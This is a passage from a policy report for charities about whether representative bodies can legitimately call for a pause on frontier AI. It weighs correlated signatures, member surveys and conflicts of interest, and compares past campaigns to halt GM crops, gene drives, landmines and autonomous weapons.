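For 60 signatories and ρ = 0.5, this is 60 divided by 30.5, or about 2. With ρ = 0.1, it is 60 divided by 6.9, or about 9. Adding hundreds more names hardly helps:

| Signatories | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A charity that signs after reading the same briefing as everyone else adds almost no evidence. If the correlation between signatories' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the 61st such signatory adds about 0.0005 of an independent judgement. A charity that reached its view from its own records, with errors unrelated to the others', would add one full judgement, about half as much as the first sixty signatories combined.

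Nobody has measured ρ for the joint statement. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because some signatories belong to the same network and campaigners tend to read the same reports. The formula also treats all signatories as equally reliable, but a press freedom group and an AI researcher are not equally reliable on a technical question. Experts' views can be correlated too. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for a few firms, and people who oppose a pause may have learned their objections from the same few sceptics.

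Goldman made a similar point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. An outsider learns nothing new about whether the guru is right by counting his followers. David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers can add some evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow. A charity that questioned several specialists before trusting one has done more to choose well than a charity that recognised a friend's name on the list.

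The formula measures signatures as evidence, but they can also exert pressure. A minister who learns nothing new about AI from a thousand signatures may still notice that a thousand organisations care. A charity may reasonably sign to add to that pressure, but it shouldn't describe the length of the list as proof that the danger is real.

### Partners, casework and citizens' panels

A charity can get technical and policy knowledge from a specialist partner, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. In a 2025 survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A charity asking for regulation could cite that result, but it is weak evidence of whether people want a halt. Partners also bring their own assumptions. If sixty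 charities all take advice from the same institute, their positions become more correlated, and a minister who sees them agree learns mainly what the institute thinks. A charity can reduce this problem by bringing its own evidence to the partnership.

That evidence can come from casework. A helpline could add a few questions to the form its advisers already fill in, asking whether AI was involved, which product it was, what happened, and what might have prevented it. After six months the charity could remove identifying details and give the results to a regulator. This costs little, and a small charity may know about a harm before any researcher does.

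The 40 fraud victims in the debt charity's statement show that this fraud happens, but not how common it is, because many victims never ring a helpline. If the number rose to 80 after a new model came out, fraudsters might be using that model, or advisers might have become better at asking about the fraud. To support a pause in training, the charity would need to link the extra cases to more capable models. A list of the tools the fraudsters used, with release dates, would help, though victims may rarely know which tool was used.

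A charity can ask people directly what the public should accept. Connected by Data did this by running its People's Panel on AI alongside the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 11 members, drawn from across England, spent a week learning about AI and deliberating. On one day they attended sessions about the future of work, watched recordings from the summit's closing session and heard from a panel of experts (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). The first recommendation recorded in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) was for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens.

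The panel showed that people without technical training can produce a recommendation that governments could discuss. But 11 people can't represent a country. Even on a panel chosen at random, a view held by one person in ten would have a 31 per cent chance of being absent. The organisers also chose much of what the members heard. Connected by Data campaigns for people to have more say over data and AI, and many of the recommendations were about that. A charity running a panel on a pause should let supporters and opponents of a pause each choose some of the speakers, and publish the list.

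A similarly named project in Greater Manchester had a narrower task. Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine people and gave them two days of training in AI, data and ethics. In four sessions, businesses and researchers then presented products or ideas for the panel to question. Members reported feeling more confident about challenging developers. That is useful to a charity whose clients have to deal with automated services, but it doesn't prove that the questions were good or that anybody changed a product.

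Charities that can't afford a panel can use existing research. Public Voices in AI, a research project, surveyed more than 3,500 people and reviewed over 300 studies of public attitudes to AI, partly to find out who earlier research had left out. A homelessness charity could check whether those studies included anyone without a fixed address and, if not, interview a dozen such people itself.

### How far civil society influences AI rules

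Even good evidence may have little effect if the charity isn't there when officials write the rules. This matters especially for technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to show they comply with a law. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee writing standards for the European Union's AI Act came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Membership isn't the same as influence, but it is hard for a charity to object to a clause if it isn't in the meeting where the clause is discussed.

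The barriers are mostly practical. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2023 that standards work took more time, money and technical expertise than many civil society organisations could spare. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends independent funding for these organisations, better technical knowledge, guaranteed access to decision-making and protection from political retaliation. These proposals match the known obstacles, but the paper doesn't test whether they would give charities more influence.

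Researchers have found it easier to measure access than influence. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes an indicator of whether governments have ways for civil society to be consulted, take part and exercise oversight. It covers planned arrangements as well as existing ones, so a government might get credit for a consultation that hasn't yet taken place. A government can also hold many meetings with charities without changing its policy.

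A charity can check its own influence more directly. Before a consultation, it can write down the exact change it wants, then compare the draft rules with the final version. If the change appears, it should read the other submissions to see who else asked for it, and ask an official why the text changed. A charity that had requested an exemption for disabled people's speech software might find that three large companies had asked for the same thing, and so could not be sure its own evidence had led to the change.

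## When a representative body can speak for its members

Most small charities can't spare anyone to attend meetings about AI rules, so they rely on a representative body to go instead. The body then speaks with its members' authority as well as its own. A hospice that calls for a pause in AI development commits only itself, but if NCVO called for one, ministers could reasonably take it as the view of thousands of charities, including some that opposed it and many that nobody had asked.

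NCVO claims to speak for more than its members. In its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), its then chair, Priya Singh, described its role as representing them "and the wider voluntary sector". Its members also vary widely. In July 2026 NCVO extended free membership to charities with incomes up to £50,000, which made about 9,000 more eligible, according to NCVO's Leigh Brimicombe. Its membership can now include, on the same terms, a village hall committee that has never used a chatbot and a charity that uses AI every day.

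Even people with similar jobs disagree about AI. *What 50 charity CEOs have to say about leadership and AI* (Basker, 2026) reports replies from 50 members of ACEVO. All used AI to some extent, and most felt conflicted about it. One, who is disabled and neurodivergent, called it essential. Another was terrified by what it might do to democracy, jobs and the distribution of power. The article is a member's blog post based on voluntary replies, so it shows that chief executives disagree but not what ACEVO thinks.

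### What these bodies have said about AI

NCVO, ACEVO, the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) and the US National Council of Nonprofits appear to have taken no public position on pausing AI development. The same appears true of the two British alliances that have lobbied most on AI, the Charity AI Task Force and the Civil Society Group. One of these bodies may have raised it in a members' newsletter or a private meeting. The British bodies' public statements on AI are mostly about helping charities to use it.

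The Centre for the Acceleration of Social Technology (CAST) and Zoe Amar's consultancy launched the Charity AI Task Force in February 2025. One of its missions is to "act as a collective voice for AI in the charity sector" (CAST, 2025). CAST's *What is the Charity AI Task Force?* lists 50 member organisations, including NCVO and SCVO. In the Task Force's *Response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), members asked for meetings with the Secretary of State and for the same support as a similar group for small businesses. They also warned that AI poses some of its greatest risks to vulnerable people, and offered charities as an early warning system.

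In the same response, the Task Force promised to help with the government's plan "at the accelerated pace that the Government has rightly identified". The plan is about spreading AI through the economy, so the Task Force could ask OpenAI to train new models more slowly without contradicting itself. But a minister who opposed a pause could quote the promise back at it. The Civil Society Group's 2025 Budget requests for training and funding were also about adoption, according to Withers' *The Civil Society Group urges the government to support charities* (2025).

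SCVO has advised charities on using AI responsibly since May 2023. In its latest Digital Call to Action, it urges them to start from what users need rather than what suppliers promise, as reported in Charity Times' *Charities should deploy AI ‘around real user needs’ not ‘internal assumptions’*. Nine in ten Scottish charities now use AI tools, up from one in ten in 2022. At NCVO, Singh (2026) wrote that the sector should help to shape technological change as well as respond to it, which would allow the sector to take a view on the pace of that change.

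Charities have asked these bodies for leadership. In February 2024 Polly Neate, then chief executive of the housing charity Shelter, said that even a charity of Shelter's size could not afford to investigate AI properly, and that sector bodies should do it. Singh, on the same panel, called investigating AI a "team sport" (Civil Society's *Charity sector bodies urged to provide more leadership on AI* (2024)). The next day, at a meeting of MPs, peers and charities, someone from the relationship charity Relate asked whether the sector should lead on the ethics and politics of AI. Ben Siggery of Surrey Wildlife Trust answered that charities needed infrastructure bodies (organisations like NCVO) to take the lead.

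The minutes of that meeting, the APPG on Charities and Volunteering's *APPG minutes* (2024), also record a question closer to the issue of a pause. Abdulsami Arjumand of the Muslim Charities Forum asked whether charities should dive into AI before assessing the risks. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which brought huge benefits and then global warming. The panel agreed that AI's arrival could not be reversed and that charities had no choice but to engage. That is a fair answer about using AI, but it leaves open whether anyone should slow its development.

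Amar told foundations in November 2026 that civil society doesn't know where it wants to be, but she was also talking about adoption. She described a spectrum from people moving towards AI at full speed to people denying its progress, Civil Society reported. If she is right, the sector hasn't settled how fast to take up AI itself, so a representative body would be rash to assume that its members agree about a moratorium. Neate's point still gives these bodies a good reason to investigate one, since few members could afford to do so themselves.

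### Three grounds for speaking

A representative body can justify taking a position by citing an interest all its members share, a policy remit they accepted when they joined, or a vote or consultation.

Tax is the clearest shared interest. The National Council of Nonprofits asks Congress to protect nonprofits in any new tax bill, and cites earlier tax changes that reduced giving, in *Tax Reconciliation 3.0* (2026). The Council on Foundations, whose members are American grant-makers, joined a letter opposing a higher tax on private foundations' investment income, according to its *Letters to Government Officials*. Few members of either body would want to pay more tax, so neither needs to ballot them before taking these positions.

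All charities also share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they may disagree about whether a moratorium would prevent one and who should bear the burden of it. A body can test whether an interest is shared by checking whether any member would lose out. The joint statement of September 2026, as published by Media Rights Agenda, would stop sales of frontier models as well as their development, so the disabled chief executive in Basker's survey might lose a tool they depend on.

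No interest is perfectly shared, as supporters of a moratorium could point out, and a body that waited for unanimity would never say anything. The National Council of Nonprofits asks Congress to reject cuts to safety net programmes, which matter far more to a food bank than to a museum. But defending food aid does the museum little harm, whereas a moratorium could harm some members a great deal.

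A representative body can best rely on its remit when its request is close to what members joined for. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, asked a House Democratic commission to build civil rights protections into any AI law, including mandatory bias testing. Organisations that join a civil rights coalition can expect it to make such a request. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, are unions whose members at least share a profession and a worry about their jobs.

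NCVO's remit on AI is less clear. In its July 2026 strategy, it promises to work in partnership on "issues that affect civil society as a whole", but says it will not lead campaigns or "issue-specific coalitions" where members or specialists are better placed (Civil Society's *NCVO signals shift away from service delivery focus in new strategy*). Losing control of AI would affect civil society as a whole, but specialist groups such as ControlAI already lead campaigning on it and know the subject better. The strategy therefore counts against NCVO leading a campaign for a moratorium, though it could still support someone else's.

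The Charity AI Task Force has a stronger claim to speak for its members, because AI is its whole subject and it aims to represent charities in shaping AI's effects. But its members joined a group for the safe and fair use of AI, and some may want frontier development to continue, so it would need to ask them before calling for a moratorium.

The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats in the US Congress, surveyed its members when Republicans were considering adding a block on state AI laws to a defence bill. A supermajority voted to oppose the block, and the caucus then announced its opposition. Members were voting on a specific proposal, and each could answer for themselves.

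A charity's chief executive often can't speak for the charity. If ACEVO balloted its members, who are chief executives, it would learn their own views. NCVO's members are organisations, so its ballot would need to ask whether each charity's trustees had agreed to the answer.

The question a body asks its members also has to be unambiguous. In July 2025 American campaign groups told President Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)). They meant a ban on state AI laws, which is almost the opposite of what the joint statement's signatories want. An American nonprofit surveyed about "an AI moratorium" might vote against it because it thinks the term means a ban on state laws.

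A representative body also can't claim a mandate from a consultation about something else. NCVO's *New strategy aims to create conditions for civil society to thrive* reports that the strategy drew on more than 800 contributions from members, partners, funders and staff. Many contributors wanted a stronger collective voice, but that doesn't show what they want NCVO to say about frontier AI.

### Illustration: 800 replies from 17,000 members

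In an invented example, a representative body emails its 17,000 members to ask whether it should support a moratorium on frontier AI. It gets 800 replies, 440 (55 per cent) in favour and 360 against. The other 16,200 members don't reply.

If all 16,200 members who didn't reply opposed the moratorium, support would be 440 out of 17,000, or 2.6 per cent. If they all supported it, support would be 16,640 out of 17,000, or 97.9 per cent. The body can't narrow this range without making assumptions about those members.

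Both extremes are very unlikely, but more ordinary assumptions also change the result:

| Assumption about who replied | Support among all 17,000 |
|---|---|
| Every member who didn't reply is opposed | 2.6% |
| Supporters were twice as likely to reply as opponents | 37.9% |
| Members' views made no difference to whether they replied | About 55% |
| Opponents were twice as likely to reply as supporters | 71.0% |
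| Every member who didn't reply is in favour | 97.9% |

In the second row, only 6.8 per cent of supporters and 3.4 per cent of opponents need to have replied. That could easily happen if a campaign group had urged its friends to respond. The majority disappears if support among the members who didn't reply is below 49.8 per cent, only about five points lower than among those who did.

The 800 respondents selected themselves, so the 55 per cent does not have the margin of error of 3.4 points (a range from 51.6 to 58.4) that it would have if they were a random sample. More replies of the same kind would shrink the calculated margin without making the sample any more representative.

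The body would do better to pick 800 members at random and telephone those who ignore the email. Suppose 600 answer and 55 per cent of them are in favour. Support among the 800 must then lie between 41.3 and 66.3 per cent, whatever the other 200 think. That range is 25 points wide instead of 95, with about the same number of answers. To be sure of a majority of the 800 even if the other 200 were all opposed, the body would need more than two thirds of the 600 in favour, and slightly more to allow for sampling error. It could reasonably set such a threshold before the vote.

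A representative body should also report the results by size of charity. If most members are tiny, counting each one equally lets them outvote the national charities, while weighting by income lets the national charities outvote them. Members should know if the answer depends on the method used.

To learn what members would think if they knew more, which a poll can't measure, the body could bring together 40 members chosen at random, let them question specialists who disagree about a moratorium, and ask what they would accept and why. The panel couldn't reliably measure opinion across the membership, because its margin of error would be about 15 points and its members would no longer be typical after two days of discussion. But it could discover that people who had voted yes were assuming their existing tools would keep working. The body could then put a better question to all its members.

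If the body has only the 800 emailed replies, it can still accurately report that "440 of the 800 members who replied support a moratorium, and 16,200 did not reply", but it should not write "our members support a moratorium".

### Alternatives to one line for everyone

A body that can't justify a single position could publish the range of its members' views. "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement of July 2026, appeared with comments from signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). NCVO could similarly print a medical charity's objections to a moratorium beside a digital rights group's case for one.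 The drawback is that ministers could quote whichever view suited them.

A representative body could also bring together the members that want to sign a joint letter. Adrian Stones, NCVO's chief people officer, writes that part of NCVO's value is in bringing organisations together, and Leigh Brimicombe expects it to do this on AI. Forty organisations signed a letter on AI and jobs in their own names, and Oxfam America and the Future of Life Institute added theirs after it had gone to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Such a letter commits only the organisations that sign it. But members' subscriptions pay for the staff who organise it, so the body should offer the same help to members who want to write against a moratorium.

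Some evidence suggests that meeting is worthwhile in itself. Harris and Macmillan (2026), in *Stronger together?*, drew on two studies of local voluntary action in England and found that voluntary organisations can gain influence with public bodies and improve relations with one another by meeting in assemblies. The finding may not apply to the global AI industry, which is much harder to influence than a council.

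A body can defend its members' right to campaign without taking a side on AI development. In its manifesto for the 2026 Scottish election, SCVO asked for safeguards for public interest advocacy and for laws against SLAPPs (lawsuits brought to silence critics), according to NEN's *Scotland’s Essential Sector*. Both might help a small charity that criticised a large AI company. The Civil Society Advisory Group wrote in the UK government's *Civil Society Covenant* that the sector's relationship with government must be able to "withstand disagreement". A body could hold ministers to that if they were annoyed by a member's call for a pause.

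Finally, it could set out conditions that most members share, once it has found out what they are. Almost half of the early respondents to the 2026 Charity Digital Skills survey worried about the accuracy of AI's answers, Amar reported, while 39 per cent worried about the environment and 38 per cent about bias. Even the commonest of these worries fell short of a majority. Members might find it easier to agree on how a pause should work if governments decided to have one:

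> Our members disagree about whether governments should pause frontier AI. If governments do pause it, they should keep existing accessibility and translation tools available and consult disabled people before deciding on exemptions.

Charities that want a pause and charities that oppose one could both support this. Members who believe catastrophe is close will find it too weak, but they can still sign something stronger themselves.

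### Interests that leaders should declare

Whatever a representative body decides, critics will look at who took part in the decision. In July 2026 NCVO's chair designate, Jude Sheeran, was also a managing director at SambaNova Systems, which makes AI chips. His article *AI can play a key role in strengthening civil society* (Sheeran, 2026) states both roles. In it he wrote that AI offers charities enormous opportunities and raises important questions about ethics and trust, but he did not mention a pause.

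Amar co-chairs the Charity AI Task Force and founded one of the two organisations that convened it. Civil Society's *New ‘charity AI task force’ set up to improve sector’s AI influence* (2025) describes that organisation as a "digital and AI consultancy". The Task Force has acknowledged that "industry partners" helped to start it. CAST has named 18 of the 50 members, and none of those 18 develops frontier AI. The Task Force should publish the full list of members before taking any position on a pause.

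A representative body's links with government can also affect how it speaks for its members. NCVO's chief executive, Kate Lee, was appointed to chair the Civil Society Council, a forum for charities and ministers that the UK government announced in *New Civil Society Council established*. The role could let NCVO raise members' concerns about AI in private, or it could make NCVO slower to criticise ministers who have rejected a pause.

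None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, or that these interests affected what the bodies have said about AI. A board member employed by a group campaigning for a pause would also have an interest to declare. In each case, the person can declare the interest and leave the discussion before the board votes. They should also stay out of drafting the members' survey, because whoever words the question can influence the answer.

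## What happened when charities tried to halt a technology

Charities have asked governments to halt technologies before, and some of those halts happened. The campaigns against genetically modified crops, gene drives, landmines, autonomous weapons and police facial recognition are worth comparing. For each, a board can ask who wanted what, how much they knew, what happened next, how much of that the campaigners caused, and who was left worse off.

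### The Five Year Freeze on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops have had their genes changed in a laboratory, for example so that they survive a weedkiller. In February 1999, 29 groups launched a campaign called the Five Year Freeze on the streets of Westminster, Times Higher Education reported. They wanted at least five years without commercial growing of GM crops, imports of GM food or patents on genetic resources for farming. A week later the campaign had 36 members, including Compassion in World Farming, according to The Irish Times' *Opponents of GM food welcome call for 5-year ban*. By late 2001 it had 120 national organisations with over 4 million members between them (GMWatch's *Govt's record on GM fails to protect the environment and consumer choice* (2001)).

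Few of these organisations knew much about genetics. The National Federation of Women's Institutes and the trade union UNISON could speak for shoppers and workers, conservation groups knew about farmland wildlife, and ActionAid and Christian Aid knew about hunger. A campaign spokeswoman told the BBC that the world already produced more than enough food and that the causes of poverty were economic and political. Development charities could support that claim from their own work without understanding genetic modification.

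In November 1999 the government announced a three-year halt to commercial GM growing while it ran trials, according to the NZ Herald. The industry agreed to wait. The trials, called the farm-scale evaluations, ran from 2000 to 2002 and covered beet, maize and oilseed rape (Champion, May and colleagues, 2003, *Crop management and agronomic context of the Farm Scale Evaluations*). For each crop, farmers split about 60 fields in half and sowed one half with a conventional variety and the other with a GM variety that tolerated a powerful weedkiller. Researchers compared the wildlife in the two halves.

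GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better (Walgate, *Mixed results in GM crop trial*). The difference came from the weedkillers, which destroy plants that insects and birds feed on. SCRI, a Scottish crop research institute, concluded that growing the GM beet and rape as the companies recommended would speed up the decline of wildlife on arable land. Campaigners objected that farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that Europe was banning, which made the GM maize look good by comparison. Joe Perry and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the ban would reduce the GM maize's advantage but not remove it.

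In March 2004 the British government approved one variety of GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions attached to the approval. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

The trials did not satisfy the coalition. In February 2004, as the five years ended, it told Tony Blair that "almost none of the Freeze's founding questions" had a satisfactory answer and promised to defend a moratorium for as long as necessary (GMWatch's *A letter to Tony Blair from 120 UK NGOs* (2004)). Its questions had also covered patents, legal liability and the effect on farmers, which no field trial could settle. The five-year pause had become one that would last until the campaigners judged that their conditions had been met. Opponents of a "temporary" AI pause expect the same, and a charity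 that supports one should decide in advance what would satisfy it.

It is hard to know how much of this the coalition caused. The House of Commons' caterers were avoiding GM ingredients by July 1998, seven months before the coalition's launch, according to The Ecologist's *Are our hands tied?*. The public was already suspicious of official assurances about food after the "mad cow disease" crisis. The coalition did not create the public's anger, but it probably made it harder for ministers to wait for that anger to pass. Its successor, GM Freeze, claims only to have "helped" keep GM crops out of British fields. Few funders will support twenty years of defending a result, and by its 21st year GM Freeze was close to shutting for lack of £25,000 in core funding (GMWatch's *GM Freeze is facing closure*), although it survived.

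### Europe's unofficial moratorium and the change in English law

The European Union stopped approving GM products at about the same time, without passing a law to do so. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU updated its rules on labelling and tracing GM products, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Although the EU denied that there was a moratorium, the WTO panel found that a general one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays" (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*).

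The five governments had chosen a condition that legislators could meet, and the EU passed the labelling and tracing rules in 2003. Approvals resumed the following year. American industry groups estimated that the delay cost about $300 million a year in lost exports, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, though they had an obvious interest in a high figure. The US government also argued that Europe's example had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research (UNCTAD). If so, the delay also harmed people who had no say in the European decision. The British coalition answered this kind of charge in Five Year Freeze's *Feeding or Fooling the World?* (2002), which attributed the claim that rejecting GM crops would starve the poor to an industry spending millions on persuasion.

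English law has since changed, mostly because scientists can now use gene editing to make small changes to a plant's own genes that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Parliament passed a law in 2023 to treat such plants differently from older GM crops, and the detailed rules took effect on 13 November 2025 (ISAAA, *Precision Breeding Act Now Live in the UK*, 2025). They apply only in England and, for now, only to plants. Companies must still get a marketing authorisation before selling the food (Food Standards Agency, *Apply for a marketing authorisation*). The restrictions on older GM crops remain, but breeders can now achieve some of the same results without making a GM crop. If a halt applied to AI systems above a certain amount of computing power, developers would probably look for a similar way round it.

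### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

The most serious accusation against such a campaign concerns Golden Rice, a GM rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Greenpeace has opposed the rice for two decades, arguing that better diets and supplements were cheaper and that the industry wanted an appealing product to win acceptance for other GM crops. In June 2016, 107 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop. Greenpeace replied that it was not blocking the rice and that the rice had failed to work. Most of the laureates had won their prizes for medicine, chemistry or physics, so the number who signed was no better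 evidence about rice breeding than the number of charities in a coalition would be.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years because of a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. This is not a count of deaths. It is measured in disability-adjusted life-years, which include both years lost to early death and years lived with blindness or illness, weighted by severity.

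The two economists assumed that Indian farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002. They used an earlier study's pessimistic forecast of its benefits, which works out at about 204,000 life-years saved a year, or 9 per cent of India's losses from vitamin A deficiency. They then discounted future benefits by about 3 per cent a year, as economists usually do. This gave a total of 5.567 million life-years saved if the rice arrived in 2002 and 4.142 million if it arrived in 2012, a loss of 1.425 million from the delay. Without discounting, they put the loss at 2.04 million.

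They also tried to measure the power of the opposition. If a government turns down a benefit that large, they reasoned, it must believe that approval carries some other cost, such as public anger. The smallest such cost that would make waiting worthwhile is:

**G = N × (r + (1 − q)h) / (r + h)**

*N* is the net benefit of starting at once ($2.76 billion, at $500 per life-year), and *r* is the discount rate (0.02955). *q* is the chance that the feared cost does not exist (0.5), and *h* is the rate at which the doubt is resolved (0.1, so resolving it takes ten years on average). The fraction is 0.614 and *G* is $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

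Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, dispute the starting date, calling it "silly" to claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 (WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020)). Seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines only in 2001, and breeders then had to cross them into varieties that grow well there. By 2008 they had reached confined field trials, according to WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*. Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay, and pointed out that the rice had not done well in test plots (WashU (2016)). They also doubted that farmers would want to plant it.

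Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had based the date on experienced breeders' expectations. They added that regulation had slowed the breeding by making it too expensive to develop several versions at once. This is a fair point, but it makes the estimate depend on how fast the work would have gone under other rules, which nobody can observe. And if the rice wasn't ready, that would explain why a government had not approved it, without assuming a hidden cost. Treating the $1.7 billion as a measure of the opposition's power therefore assumes that the opposition caused the delay.

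Using their own 204,000 life-years a year, undiscounted, the loss in India up to 2012 depends heavily on two judgements:

| Year Indian farmers could have begun | Opposition caused all the delay | Half of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.04 million | 1.02 million | 204,000 |
| 2007 | 1.02 million | 510,000 | 102,000 |
| 2010 | 408,000 | 204,000 | 41,000 |
| After 2012 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

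Most of the estimates are still large. A campaigner who rejects the headline estimate has to explain which of the others is more accurate and why.

The Philippines provides better evidence of campaigners' effect, because campaigners there stopped a crop that regulators had already approved. In July 2021 it became the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially. Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, went to court, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" (Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*). The court barred commercial growing until government agencies submitted proof of safety. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already cleared the rice, according to PhilRice, the government institute that helped to develop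 it. No new technology can offer full certainty, so a halt that lasts until certainty is reached may never end. Greenpeace (2024) welcomed the ruling and described it as, in effect, a moratorium.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025)). In June 2026 MASIPAG referred to Supreme Court rulings on Golden Rice, but it is unclear what the court decided (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*). The halt has not spread to similar crops, and in May 2026 the Philippine authorities approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc (ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026)).

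### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Opponents fear that nobody could recall a gene drive after its release.

In December 2016, more than 160 civil society groups, including Friends of the Earth International and the peasant farmers' movement La Via Campesina, asked governments at the UN biodiversity convention's meeting in Mexico for a moratorium on gene drives. They wanted to stop development and experiments as well as release into the wild, which would have ended the research that could show whether the danger was real. Many of the groups had long experience of farming and conservation, but few worked on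 malaria.

Governments urged caution but did not agree to a moratorium. When they returned to the subject in Egypt in 2018, they decided that a release should follow a case-by-case risk assessment, and that developers should, "as appropriate", seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Many African governments had opposed a ban because their citizens were dying of malaria. The campaigners can take some credit for the language on consent, which gives a village a stronger basis for refusing a release.

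The question divided conservationists too. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and charities, voted on a motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species. The motion failed by one vote, and the union instead adopted a policy of judging each case separately. Some conservation groups want to keep the option of using gene drives against rats that eat seabirds' eggs on remote islands.

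Two months earlier, researchers had suffered a setback that mattered more to them. Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, an international research group, to end its work in the country after the group released modified mosquitoes that did not contain a gene drive. Local campaigners had opposed the project, but the government was also hostile to foreign organisations in general, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigners influenced the decision.

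The harm from delaying gene drives is still hypothetical. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would result in 60,000 more deaths, counting only from the year it was ready and safe. The dispute over Golden Rice shows how easily people misjudge when a technology is ready and safe.

### Landmines

The campaign against landmines began with people who had treated the wounded. Handicap International fitted artificial legs to Cambodian refugees, and the Mines Advisory Group cleared mines by hand. In 1991 Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. Surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) documented children's mine injuries, and armies could not dispute these hospital records as they could the charities' views on strategy.

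In October 1992 six organisations, including these two charities, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They wanted governments to end the use, production, stockpiling and trade of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The ICRC also challenged the military case for these mines. In 1996 it published a study of past wars that found little evidence that the mines had decided battles, and it persuaded dozens of serving and retired officers to endorse the conclusion.

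Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrictions. Canada then invited governments willing to accept a full ban to sign a treaty by the end of 1997, and the negotiators allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions and stayed out when it did not get them. Russia and China also stayed out. 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

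The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The charities deserve more credit here than in any of the other four campaigns, because they supplied the evidence and helped to write the treaty. But they needed Canada, Norway, Austria and other governments to get it adopted. The burden fell on armies, which gave up a cheap weapon, but for more than twenty years most of them seemed not to miss it.

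After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of the countries most exposed to Russia decided they could no longer safely stay in the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, since the treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal during a war. More than 160 countries remain members. All six countries pointed to Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines on a huge scale. A government that paused AI development while a rival continued would face the same pressure, possibly within months.

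### Autonomous weapons

Some veterans of the landmine campaign tried to act earlier the next time. In April 2013 a coalition of nonprofits launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, before autonomous weapons were in wide use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, so whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit. The coalition now wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest. Its members include human rights lawyers and roboticists, but in 2013 they had no hospital records of casualties from these weapons to show ministers.

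Charities campaigning against autonomous weapons have persuaded most governments. The UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 in 2023 to address the dangers of these weapons and 166 to 3 in 2024 to hold further talks. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an international instrument, but none of these votes is binding.

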